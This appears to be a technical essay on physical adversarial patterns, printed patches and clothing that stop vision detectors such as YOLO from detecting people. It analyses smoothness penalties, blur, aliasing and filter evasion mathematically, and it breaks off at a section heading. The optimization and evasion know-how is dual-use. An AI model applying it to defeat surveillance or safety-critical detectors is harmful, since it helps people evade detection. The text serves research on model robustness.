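# Smooth, low-frequency and natural-looking constraints on physical adversarial patterns

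## Printed adversarial patterns and the three reasons to constrain them

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed design, such as a poster, sticker or garment, that makes a computer-vision model misinterpret a camera image. Researchers compute the design by adjusting its colours step by step until the model's output is wrong. Without constraints, this search tends to produce garish, fine-grained noise, so since 2016 many research groups have restricted it to patterns that are smooth, coarse or natural-looking. They do this for different reasons, and a restriction that serves one purpose may not help with another.

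A shirt by the artist Simon Weckert is a recent example of a printed adversarial pattern. Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, described it in August 2026 based on the artist's own account. Two weeks later Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, tried it. Koebler stood in front of a camera that used YOLO, a family of open-source detectors, and the software drew a green box labeled "PERSON" around him. When he held up the shirt, a button-down with blurry green and pink blobs, the box vanished, and it came back when he took the shirt away. A detector is a model that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence score.

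The demonstration used one kind of detector, with no count of successes and failures. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) acknowledges that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that outsiders cannot check how the shirt would affect the police cameras at Berlin's Kottbusser Tor, which prompted the work. Weckert also says that people can still see the wearer even when the model does not detect them.

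### From a changed file to a printed patch

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed so that a model gives a wrong output. In a digital file the change can be tiny. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and capped the change to any value at a limit $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 16$, a value of 120 may move no further than 104 or 136, which people perceive as slight noise if they perceive it at all. Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, takes one step:

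$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y))$$

Here $X$ is the image, $y$ its correct class and $J$ the model's loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_X J$ shows whether raising or lowering that pixel value increases the loss, and the attack changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 pixel values, so changes too small to notice individually can together cause the model to misclassify the image.

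A patch replaces this limit with a limit on location, so the designer may give pixels any colour, but only inside one region. Kurakin and colleagues contrasted their own work with a face recognition attack from the same year, in which Sharif and colleagues could greatly change the pixels on a pair of glasses frames but no others.

A patch is therefore visible, and it also has further to travel before it reaches the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the image that the model finally receives as

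$$x_{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

where $\delta$ is the designed pattern, $\mathcal{M}$ the printing or other manufacture, $\mathcal{R}$ the camera's re-sampling of the printed object, and $c$ the conditions of the scene, such as light and distance. A digital attack skips both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{R}$. Each of them loses some of the pattern, which is why Wang and colleagues allow physical patterns to be "perceptible but not conspicuous" where they expect digital ones to be invisible.

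### How a patch is optimized through a detector

Training a neural network changes the model's weights while the images stay fixed. Designing a patch is similar, except that it changes the patch's pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

Weckert trained his pattern with the open-source code from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The program pastes the current pattern onto people in photographs, applies random changes that imitate printing and filming, runs the detector and reads the confidence scores. It then uses gradient descent to lower those scores, working backwards through the detector to find how each part of the pattern affects them, making a small adjustment and repeating the process. Hu and colleagues apply gradient descent to a small network that generates the pattern, while others apply it directly to the pixels.

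The scores are a good target because a detector discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a person's box scores 0.90. If each adjustment lowers the score by 0.01, then after 41 adjustments the score is 0.49 and the detector discards the box. Human observers still see a person. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert explains that these systems learned only "what humans statistically look like" in their training images.

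Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, state the whole task in one expression:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_i')\right] + \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

For YOLOv2, the detector they attacked first, $f$ is the highest score of any "person" box in video frame $i$ with the pattern $\delta$ added. The term $g$ is total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of smoothness relative to attack strength. Many papers also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce, a separate constraint that is often used alongside smoothness.

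The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random changes such as rotation, scale, brightness and noise. Optimizing for that average is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose pattern A gives a person detection scores of 0.10 from the front, 0.90 from the side and 0.80 in shade, while pattern B gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35. Optimizing for the front view alone would favor A. Averaged over all three conditions, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so EOT would favor B, which keeps the person below a threshold of 0.5 in every condition.

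### Average precision, success rates and transfer

Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector finds a class of object, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. For example, a detector might return four boxes for a set of photographs with four people in it. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision at each correct box is the share of boxes so far that are correct, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed person contributes 0, so the average over the four people is 0.69. If a patch removes two of the correct boxes and leaves the third ahead of the wrong one, AP falls to 0.25. Some benchmarks smooth this calculation slightly. A box normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together.

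Hu and colleagues treated the detector's own output on unaltered photographs as the ground truth, so their clean AP is 1.000 by construction. Their pattern lowered it to 0.362, while a texture of random colours lowered it to 0.963. The 0.963 is a fairer baseline than 1.000 because any large object on a person's chest covers part of the person.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim. If a detector misses the wearer in 150 of 200 frames, ASR is 75%. Researchers define a miss differently. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts a frame as a success if no person box with confidence above 0.5 matches the wearer. Hu and colleagues average the rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If the wearer's box scores 0.45, the frame counts as a full success under the single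 threshold and five-ninths of a success under the average.

The denominator varies too. The formula in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) counts only objects that the detector finds when there is no attack. If a detector misses 10 of 100 people without an attack and 60 with one, including the original 10, a plain count gives 60% and this formula gives 56% (50 of 90). Differences of a few percentage points between papers therefore mean little unless the papers use the same rules.

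Success also depends on which model the designer used. In a white-box attack, the designer has full access to the model under attack and optimizes the pattern on it. In a transfer attack, the designer creates the pattern without using the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues made a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimized on Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and the clothes hid their wearers from it in 96% of frames. The same clothes succeeded in 5% of frames against a version of Faster R-CNN hardened by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images.

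Hu and colleagues also concede that the transferability of their textures "is not very good", and Weckert told Koebler that each new version of YOLO will need a new pattern. Swearingen, a rival maker of such clothing, told Fast Company (2026) that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that the goal now is to find one pattern that works on many. No test results support the claim to have solved the single-model problem, but Swearingen is right that the difficulty lies in fooling many models with one pattern.

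### The early doubt about cameras

In 2016 it was unclear whether adversarial examples could still fool a classifier when photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the photos and gave them to an image classifier. They took no steps to make the perturbations robust to this process. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of perturbed images the classifier labelled correctly after printing and photographing, out of those that had misled it as digital files.

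The camera undid 12.5% of the fast method's attacks at $\epsilon = 16$ and 61.1% at $\epsilon = 2$. The attacks that survived least often at $\epsilon = 16$ came from a method that takes many small steps towards the class the model considers least likely, which yields a much finer perturbation. The camera undid 72.2% of those. The individual percentages are rough, because each setting used 102 images and the rates count only those that had fooled the model as digital files, but finer perturbations survived less often throughout.

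Simulated distortions gave similar results. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of attacks built up in small steps. When Kurakin and colleagues picked only images whose digital versions the classifier got wrong with high confidence, the many-step attacks survived printing and photographing less often. They suggest that such attacks reach high confidence through subtle pixel patterns that photographing disrupts.

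*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a harsher result from a similar experiment with six images. Printing destroyed purely digital perturbations with limits from 2 to 16, so the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack computed its loss from photographs of the prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Near-invisible printed changes can therefore fool a classifier, at least on a flat sheet in front of a known camera.

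Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a flat sheet photographed head-on is an easy case, because distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches a stop sign. They printed perturbed stop signs, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and compared YOLO's detection rate with its rate on unperturbed prints at the same distance. For a many-step attack, the detection rate on perturbed signs was 45% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and 96% at 1.5 metres. On the road, the detector labelled one perturbed sign a "sports ball" in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple majority vote over frames would protect a car.

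The evidence from Lu and colleagues is weaker than their title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the clean prints, which left little room for any attack to show an effect. Unlike EOT, none of their attacks averaged over distances. In one of their own tests, a fast-method attack on a traffic-sign classifier grew stronger with distance rather than weaker, and relative detection fell from 70% to 23%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser perturbation, which remained recognizable from further away. Coarse patterns survive distance better because blur and resampling remove fine detail first.

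Lu, Sibai and Fabry were three of the four researchers who had asked whether anyone could build examples that work under most viewing conditions. Five months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they answered with a construction that misled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. They made physical objects with it, though it needed large perturbations. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) contrasts the original claim with another attack, which altered road signs and achieved high success rates in drive-by tests.

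Clothing is harder still, because cloth wrinkles. Xu and colleagues added simulated wrinkles to the random changes in their optimization and reported success rates against YOLOv2 of 74% in digital tests and 57% with a real shirt. An earlier patch, designed for a sheet of cardboard, reached 18% on a T-shirt. The doubt raised in 2017 therefore holds for small perturbations designed without regard to the camera, but not for large ones designed with the camera in mind, which are easy to see.

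### Surviving the camera, escaping notice, passing filters

Once adversarial patterns became visible, designers had three reasons to constrain them. The first is to help the pattern survive printing and photographing, so that enough of it reaches the model after the ink, lens and pixel grid have altered it. The second is to make the pattern look unremarkable to people, whose judgement depends on the setting as much as on the pattern. The third is to get the pattern past automated filters, which depends on the statistic each filter computes.

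Later papers often merge these aims under words such as "stealth" or "natural". Wei and colleagues describe a "trilemma" of effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness, in which stealthiness means evading human eyes. The trilemma has no separate category for evading software that detects patches, which works quite differently from an eye. Zhang and colleagues describe several kinds of this software. One measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and damps the regions where the differences are large. Others slide a window across the image and flag areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually disordered. Some use a second neural network, trained to find patches. A pattern of large soft blobs could pass a check for sharp edges and still be obvious to people who see it.

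Some published patterns meet one aim and fail another. The least-likely-class images of Kurakin and colleagues looked like ordinary photographs with a little noise, but most stopped working when photographed with a camera. Weckert's shirt fools YOLO through a camera but is conspicuous to people. He reports no test of it against a filter.

The clothes that Zhang and colleagues optimized on the standard detector still had a 96% success rate after printing. The sharp-difference filter cut the rate to 28%, and a filter that combines entropy and sharpness cut it to 25%. Two defences that rely on trained patch-finders left it at 96%, which suggests that they found nothing useful to remove.

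Zhang and colleagues then optimized another set of clothes jointly on the standard detector and two defended versions of it. They penalized total variation but left out the part of an earlier method that makes clothing resemble camouflage, because they were not trying to make the clothes look natural. The new clothes succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of nine defences, including both filters that had stopped most attacks by the earlier clothes.

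## What blur and resampling do to a printed pattern

A short calculation estimates how much of a printed pattern's fine and coarse detail survives at a given distance. It treats a photograph as a blur followed by sampling on a grid of pixels. Levoy (2016), in *Sampling and pixels*, explains the sensor's part: each pixel records the average brightness over a small square, which amounts to blurring the image with a pixel-sized box and then reading one value per pixel. The lens adds its own blur before that. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, combines both blurs in one function $h$, the smudge that a single point of light leaves on the sensor, and writes the photograph as

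$$I[n] = (I^{\text{cont}} * h)(n)$$

where $I^{\text{cont}}$ is the continuous scene, $n$ numbers the pixels and $*$ stands for convolution, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its surroundings.

### How blur weakens each frequency

One simple blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. It turns stripes one pixel wide, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, into a uniform grey of 0.5. Stripes two pixels wide, with values 0, 0, 1, 1, become 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, so they keep half their contrast. Stripes twenty pixels wide change only at their edges.

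The same effect has an exact form for stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave. Let $f$ be their spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. If $h$ is symmetric, blurring gives

$$\int h(t)\cos\big(2\pi f(x-t)\big)\,dt = \cos(2\pi f x)\int h(t)\cos(2\pi f t)\,dt$$

The wave keeps its frequency and position, and the blur only multiplies it by the second integral, a number that depends on $f$. For a Gaussian blur, which weights the surroundings by a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, that number is

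$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

Any image is a sum of such waves, so $H$ describes how the blur affects any pattern. Because $f$ is squared in the exponent, contrast falls slowly at first and then steeply as $f$ increases.

Pixel averaging also multiplies a pattern's contrast by $\sin(\pi f)/(\pi f)$, where $f$ is the pattern's frequency in cycles per pixel. This factor reaches zero at one cycle per pixel. SPIE's *Detector Footprint Modulation Transfer Function* explains that one whole cycle then fits on each pixel, so every pixel collects the same amount of light wherever the stripes fall. At half a cycle per pixel, the factor is $2/\pi$ according to opticks' *Static Contributors to the MTF*, a loss of about 36% of the contrast. A Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ of about 0.3 pixels has nearly the same effect, so when a photograph's total blur is near one pixel, most of it comes from other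 sources, such as the lens, poor focus or movement.

The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is half a cycle per pixel, the Nyquist limit, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Near this limit, the sampled image also depends on how the pattern lines up with the pixels. Greivenkamp (2014), in *Optical Design and Instrumentation II*, notes that shifting the input by a fraction of a pixel can change a sampled image in ways that a simple blur would not. Stripes at exactly the limit may line up with the pixels and remain visible, or straddle them and come out grey. Blur usually removes most of the contrast at this frequency, however. Shocher calculates that a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel leaves 0.7% of it.

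### What survives at 4 metres and at 20

Moving a pattern away from the camera leaves the print unchanged but squeezes its cycles into fewer pixels. For a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels, an object of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans $FW/d$ pixels. With $F = 1{,}000$, a patch 40 cm wide spans 100 pixels at 4 metres and 20 pixels at 20 metres. A pattern with $k$ cycles across the patch therefore has a frequency of $f = kd/(FW)$ cycles per pixel. Putting this into $H(f)$ with $\sigma = 1$ pixel gives the share of contrast that each pattern keeps:

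| Cycles across the patch | 4 m (100 pixels) | 10 m (40 pixels) | 20 m (20 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 29% |
| 10 | 82% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 45% | 0.7% | above the Nyquist limit |

A pattern of 10 cycles keeps 82% of its contrast at 4 metres, so a designer would see little reason to avoid it at that distance. At 20 metres it is gone, while a pattern of 2 cycles still keeps 82%. The two percentages match because the loss depends only on the product of cycles and distance. A pattern of $k$ cycles loses half its contrast at about $75/k$ metres, which is 37 metres for 2 cycles, 15 for 5 and 7.5 for 10.

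These figures depend heavily on the assumed blur. At 20 metres, the pattern with 5 cycles keeps 73% of its contrast if $\sigma$ is 0.5 pixels and 0.7% if $\sigma$ is 2, so a slightly unfocused camera can reduce contrast as much as a large increase in distance. Contrast also depends on viewing angle. A patch turned 60 degrees from the camera looks half as wide, so its vertical stripes lose as much contrast as they would at twice the distance, while its horizontal stripes are unaffected.

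The detector's own software can shrink the image again. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that detectors resize images before processing them, which mixes neighbouring colours much as distance does. If the software reduces each frame to a third of its width, the focal length in the example drops from 1,000 pixels to 333, and the patch at 20 metres spans fewer than 7 pixels. At that size, the Nyquist limit allows at most three cycles of a pattern across the patch, however sharp the lens.

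Scale may explain some failed attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches with a drone camera and found them ineffective overall. A patch's pixel scale in the drone's photo differs from its scale in the file and changes with the drone's distance. We can't tell from the calculation above how much of the failure came from scale, because lighting and printing also changed the patches.

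### Aliasing, and why the resizing method matters

Unlike blur, sampling records frequencies above the Nyquist limit as lower ones, an error known as aliasing, which Levoy describes as "high frequencies masquerading as low frequencies".

Suppose the patch at 20 metres has 18 cycles across its 20 pixels, so the wave advances by 0.9 of a cycle from one pixel to the next. At the pixel centres, this gives the same values as moving back by 0.1 of a cycle, so the recorded image shows 2 broad cycles across the patch instead of the 18 that were printed.

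The strength of these false stripes depends on how much the image was blurred before sampling. If software picks single points from a sharp image, the stripes appear at full contrast. Averaging over each pixel cuts their contrast to 11%, and a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel removes them almost completely. Blurring first is therefore the standard remedy for aliasing, and the blur has to be wider the more the image is shrunk.

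Popular software did not always widen its filter to match the reduction when shrinking an image. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank an image of a circle to an eighth of its size with several image libraries. The Python library PIL widened its filter and produced a clean circle. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow, with their default settings, kept the filter at a fixed width and produced jagged, broken outlines. The paper is about how researchers score image generators, but a patch simulation that uses the same defaults has the same problem.

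A program might shrink a digital patch from 100 pixels wide to 20 to imitate a distance of 20 metres. A fixed-width bilinear filter averages only the input pixels next to each sampling point. When the reduction is exactly fivefold, the usual alignment puts each sampling point on a pixel centre, so the program keeps every fifth pixel and ignores the rest. A pattern that repeats 18 times across the patch then becomes a false pattern that repeats twice, at full contrast. A bilinear filter five times as wide reduces the false pattern's contrast to about 1%.

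*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) describes bilinear shrinking as a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and attributes the weakness of patches on small figures to it. That description is accurate if the filter is widened to match the amount of shrinking, but a fixed-width filter turns much of the fine detail into false coarse detail. An optimizer working through a fixed-width filter could learn fine detail that forms a useful coarse pattern only after this faulty shrinking. The patch would score well in digital tests but fail in print, because a real lens would blur the detail away before the image was sampled.

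Even a filter that widens correctly only approximates a camera. Shocher shows that the usual rule adds too much blur when a program shrinks a photograph to imitate distance. Suppose the camera's blur is Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$ pixel and the photograph is reduced to half size. A real photograph from twice the distance would have a blur variance of 4, measured in the original pixels. The near photograph already has a variance of 1, so the program should add 3, but the usual rule adds 4. A digitally pasted patch has no lens blur, so it needs the full 4. A program that adds the same blur to the patch and the background will therefore get one of them wrong.

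In optical simulations of a camera at twice the original distance, Shocher's corrected method had a relative error of 0.15, compared with 0.53 for ordinary cubic resizing. At three times the distance, the errors were 0.20 and 0.91. The advantage was much smaller on photographs from two real cameras, where the method beat the usual stretched filter by 0.2 to 0.6 decibels. Shocher also reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 pixels to 255, either directly or in several steps. With standard libraries, changing only the number of steps changed some of a classifier's predictions. Papers that test patches at simulated distances should therefore state how they resized the images. The most faithful simulation would blur the patch as the camera does, then apply the detector's own resizing, including any aliasing.

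### Surviving the blur is not enough

A pattern can reach the model intact and still have no effect on it. To see what else matters, let $x$ be the camera image with a plain grey patch in it, $\delta$ the difference between the printed pattern and plain grey, and $B$ the camera's blur and sampling. The model receives $x + B\delta$. For a small change, its loss $J$ is approximately

$$J(x + B\delta) \approx J(x) + \langle g, B\delta\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla J(x)$$

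The gradient $g$ measures how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the gradient and the blurred pattern. If the two are unrelated, the positive and negative terms cancel and the pattern has no effect on the loss, even at full contrast.

The same sum can run over frequencies. Leaving aliasing aside,

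$$\langle g, B\delta\rangle = \sum_f \overline{\hat g(f)}\; H(f)\; \hat\delta(f)$$

where the hats denote Fourier transforms, which split an image into its waves, and the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which accounts for how the waves line up. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of the gradient is itself the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. So $\hat g(f)$ measures how sensitive the model is to frequency $f$. A frequency contributes to the attack only if the pattern contains it, the camera passes it and the model responds to it.

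At 20 metres, for example, blur leaves 82% of a 2-cycle pattern and 29% of a 5-cycle pattern. The finer pattern has the larger effect if the model is four times as sensitive to it (1.16 against 0.82), but the smaller effect if the model is only twice as sensitive (0.58 against 0.82). The best frequency is therefore a trade-off between the camera's blur and the model's sensitivity. It also changes with distance, because the model's sensitivity depends on cycles per pixel, which increase as the wearer moves away.

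*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) measured this sensitivity by adding noise of one frequency at a time to test images and plotting the results as heat maps. When *AugMix* (2019) applied the same method to a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the model tolerated low-frequency noise but misclassified more than 80% of images at high frequencies. If that held everywhere, smooth patterns would use the frequencies at which models are hardest to fool.

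It does not hold everywhere. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that standard models trained on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, respond to a wide range of frequencies, and that their sensitivity to each frequency depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training made models more sensitive to low frequencies. A patch can also make up for a model's low sensitivity by using high contrast, which faint noise cannot do. The best degree of smoothness therefore has to be found separately for each model.

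*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) shows how much a patch may rely on fine detail. Shao optimized a patch 70 pixels wide to make an image classifier name a chosen class, and it succeeded on 89.4% of 1,000 images. Blurring the patch with a Gaussian filter three pixels wide cut the success rate to 47.8%. Shifting all its colours by the same amount, which leaves the differences between pixels intact, had almost no effect (90.8%). Blur weakened patches restricted to a narrow range of brightness even more, and the success rate of the most restricted patch fell from 74.2% to 10.1%.

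Shao's conclusion that local texture is the key feature in deceiving the classifier is too broad, because the optimization varied the patch's position, rotation and scale but included no blur. Nothing in the optimization discouraged fine texture, so the experiment cannot show how well a patch designed to withstand blur would have worked.

Fine detail may also have been lost when laboratories copied patches from one another's papers. *Area is all you need* (2023) reports failing to reproduce the published success of some attacks. It suggests that compiling the conference papers shrank the printed images of the patches and smoothed away detail they needed. This is a guess, but the calculations above make it a reasonable one.

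### Blur in the simulation already filters the gradient

The obvious remedy is to include the blur in the optimization. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes a patch that worked on screen but failed when printed, because the camera and printer could not reproduce its finest details. Adding a Gaussian blur and reducing the brightness in each round of optimization produced a patch that worked in the real world. Because both changes were made at once, the effect of the blur can't be separated from that of the lower brightness.

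Simulated blur also changes how the pattern itself develops. The optimizer adjusts $\delta$, so it needs the gradient with respect to $\delta$, which the chain rule gives as

$$\nabla_\delta J = B^{\top} g$$

For a symmetric blur, $B^{\top}$ is the same as $B$, so the optimizer receives a blurred gradient in which the amplitude at each frequency $f$ has been reduced by the factor $H(f)$.

Suppose the model is equally sensitive to a 2-cycle and a 10-cycle pattern, and the simulation covers only the 20-metre view. Plain gradient descent then changes the 2-cycle part of the patch 114 times as fast as the 10-cycle part. When the coarse part has moved by half the brightness range, the fine part has moved by less than half a percent of it. Many patches start as random noise, so their finest components stay close to their random starting values. The finished patch looks grainy, but this leftover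 grain has almost no effect on the model because the blur removes it before the image reaches the model.

A gradient check by Bagley and colleagues shows the same mechanism with a different filter. Their method groups a patch's pixels into regions of uniform colour, and in the check they adjusted an image to make its grouped version match a target. The grouped version came to resemble the target closely, but traces of the original image remained in the raw pixels. The grouping discarded these traces, so removing them would not have improved the match.

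This suggests that a smoothness penalty may add little to an optimization that already includes realistic blur. A total-variation penalty would remove the leftover grain and make the patch look cleaner without making the attack stronger. This is an inference from the formulas, and it could be wrong in several ways.

An optimized pattern can still contain fine detail if the simulation includes close views. At 4 metres a 10-cycle pattern keeps 82% of its contrast, so an optimizer that averages over near and far views is likely to develop it. Blur suppresses only the detail that is lost in every simulated view. The optimizer can also introduce fine detail. The fast method that Kurakin and colleagues tested uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which turns a smooth gradient into hard-edged blocks that contain high frequencies. Adam, which rescales each pixel's step by the size of its past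 gradients, can also restore some of the fine detail that the blur removed.

The prediction would reverse if the simulation's resizing caused aliasing. Fine detail would then reach the model as false, coarser patterns and receive a strong gradient. A smoothness penalty would suppress this detail, which works only on screen, and could make the printed patch stronger.

In digital tests, Bagley and colleagues found a negligible difference between patches trained with and without a total variation penalty. That fits the inference, though the grouping had already removed fine detail from both sets. A direct test would train pairs of patches that differ only in the penalty, with and without simulated blur, and photograph them over a range of distances. If the inference is right, the penalty should help mainly the patches trained without blur. An easier check would be to start the optimization from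 plain grey instead of random noise, since the patch should then come out smooth without the penalty.

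## Total variation penalties, 2016 to 2026

The total variation (TV) penalty was one of the first constraints researchers placed on printed adversarial patterns, and new attacks still used it in 2026. The usual justification is that cameras capture smooth patterns more faithfully. But an optimization that simulates realistic blur already suppresses fine detail by blurring the gradient, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds.

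### From image denoising to adversarial eyeglasses

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025), in *TACO*, trace the total variation formula to a 1992 paper by Rudin, Osher and Fatemi on removing noise from images. Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ at random, so lowering an image's total variation while keeping it close to the original tends to remove the noise.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied TV to neural networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015). To see what a network retains about a picture, they recorded the network's internal response to it and searched for another image that produced the same response. Many images do, including noisy ones, and the TV penalty steered the search towards images that look more like photographs. An adversarial attack is a similar search, and fine noise can satisfy its objective too.

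Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter brought the penalty to physical attacks in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the earliest of more than 40 physical attacks listed in the survey by Wei and colleagues. They printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system take the wearer for someone else. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, give their smoothness term as

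$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

where $r$ is the pattern, $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in value between the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ and the pixel below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between the same pixel and the one to its right. Sharif and colleagues added this to the attack's own loss:

$$\min_r\ \sum_{x \in X} L(x+r,\,c) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

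Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, and $L$ is small when the network identifies the wearer as person $c$. The term $NPS$ penalizes colours that the printer cannot reproduce, and the weights $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

Sharif and colleagues added the total variation (TV) term for two reasons. Natural images consist largely of regions where colour changes gradually, so a smoother pattern should be less conspicuous. Cameras are also unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so a smoother pattern should survive photography. These claims need separate evidence, because eyeglass frames covered in soft, bright blobs have low TV and can still attract attention.

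Later papers sometimes overstate the early evidence about cameras. Singh and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the finding that abrupt pixel changes cause camera errors, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed digital images and did not photograph prints.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé extended the approach to person detection in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019). Their patch, printed on cardboard and held in front of the body, hid people from YOLOv2. They replaced the face recognition loss with the detector's highest objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object, and kept the penalties on total variation and unprintable colours. When Xu and colleagues tried the patch on a T-shirt, its success rate was only 18%.

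### Sharp edges cost no more than gradual ones

Along a single row of pixels, TV is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Some papers add up the squares of the differences instead and still call the result total variation. The two sums can rank the same patterns differently:

| Five pixels in a row | Sum of absolute differences (TV) | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Step: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
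| Ramp: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Alternation: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

The step and the ramp have the same TV because both rise from 0 to 1 without falling, and TV measures the total change in value regardless of how abrupt it is. The alternation changes between 0 and 1 four times, so its TV is four times as large. A TV penalty therefore discourages oscillation but does nothing to soften a single sharp edge. With squared differences, the ramp's penalty is a quarter of the step's, which favors spreading each edge over several pixels.

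Mahendran and Vedaldi found that plain TV left isolated spikes in some of their reconstructions, because it doesn't penalize a spike more for being sharp. They removed the spikes by switching to squared differences. Sharif and colleagues kept the square root, so their penalty imposes a different constraint from the one that removed the spikes.

The two sums also treat faint grain differently. The absolute value of a difference $d$ between neighbours falls at the same rate whether $d$ is 0.02 or 0.9, so a TV penalty pushes equally hard on both and tends to flatten faint grain completely. The square of $d$ falls at a rate of $2d$, so a squared penalty pushes 45 times harder on the large difference and has little effect on the small one. TV is therefore best at removing the faint grain left over from a random starting pattern.

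Gradient descent on the squared penalty is itself a form of blurring. With a suitable step size, one update replaces each pixel's value $x_i$ by

$$x_i + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_i + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{i-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{i+1}$$

A squared penalty behaves much like applying a mild blur at every step of the optimization, while the attack loss restores whatever detail the attack needs. It is the same simple blur that turned one-pixel stripes grey in the earlier example. Plain TV has no equivalent blur, because it leaves sharp edges in place and sharp edges contain high frequencies.

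In two dimensions, the TV of a black-and-white design is roughly the total length of its edges. A checkerboard 300 pixels wide has 1,200 pixels of internal edge if its squares are 100 pixels wide, and 17,400 if they are 10 pixels wide. An edge is worth keeping if it lowers the attack loss by more than the product of its length, its contrast and the penalty's weight. For small changes, the reduction in loss and the penalty both grow in proportion to the edge's contrast, so an edge worth keeping at low contrast is usually worth keeping at high contrast too. This may be why TV-penalized patches often consist of bold, flat blobs.

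A design also has the same TV whether it is printed 20 cm or 2 metres wide, and whether the camera is near or far, but how much detail the camera captures depends on both print size and distance. A penalty weight that suits one distance may be too weak or too strong at another.

### Versions of the penalty

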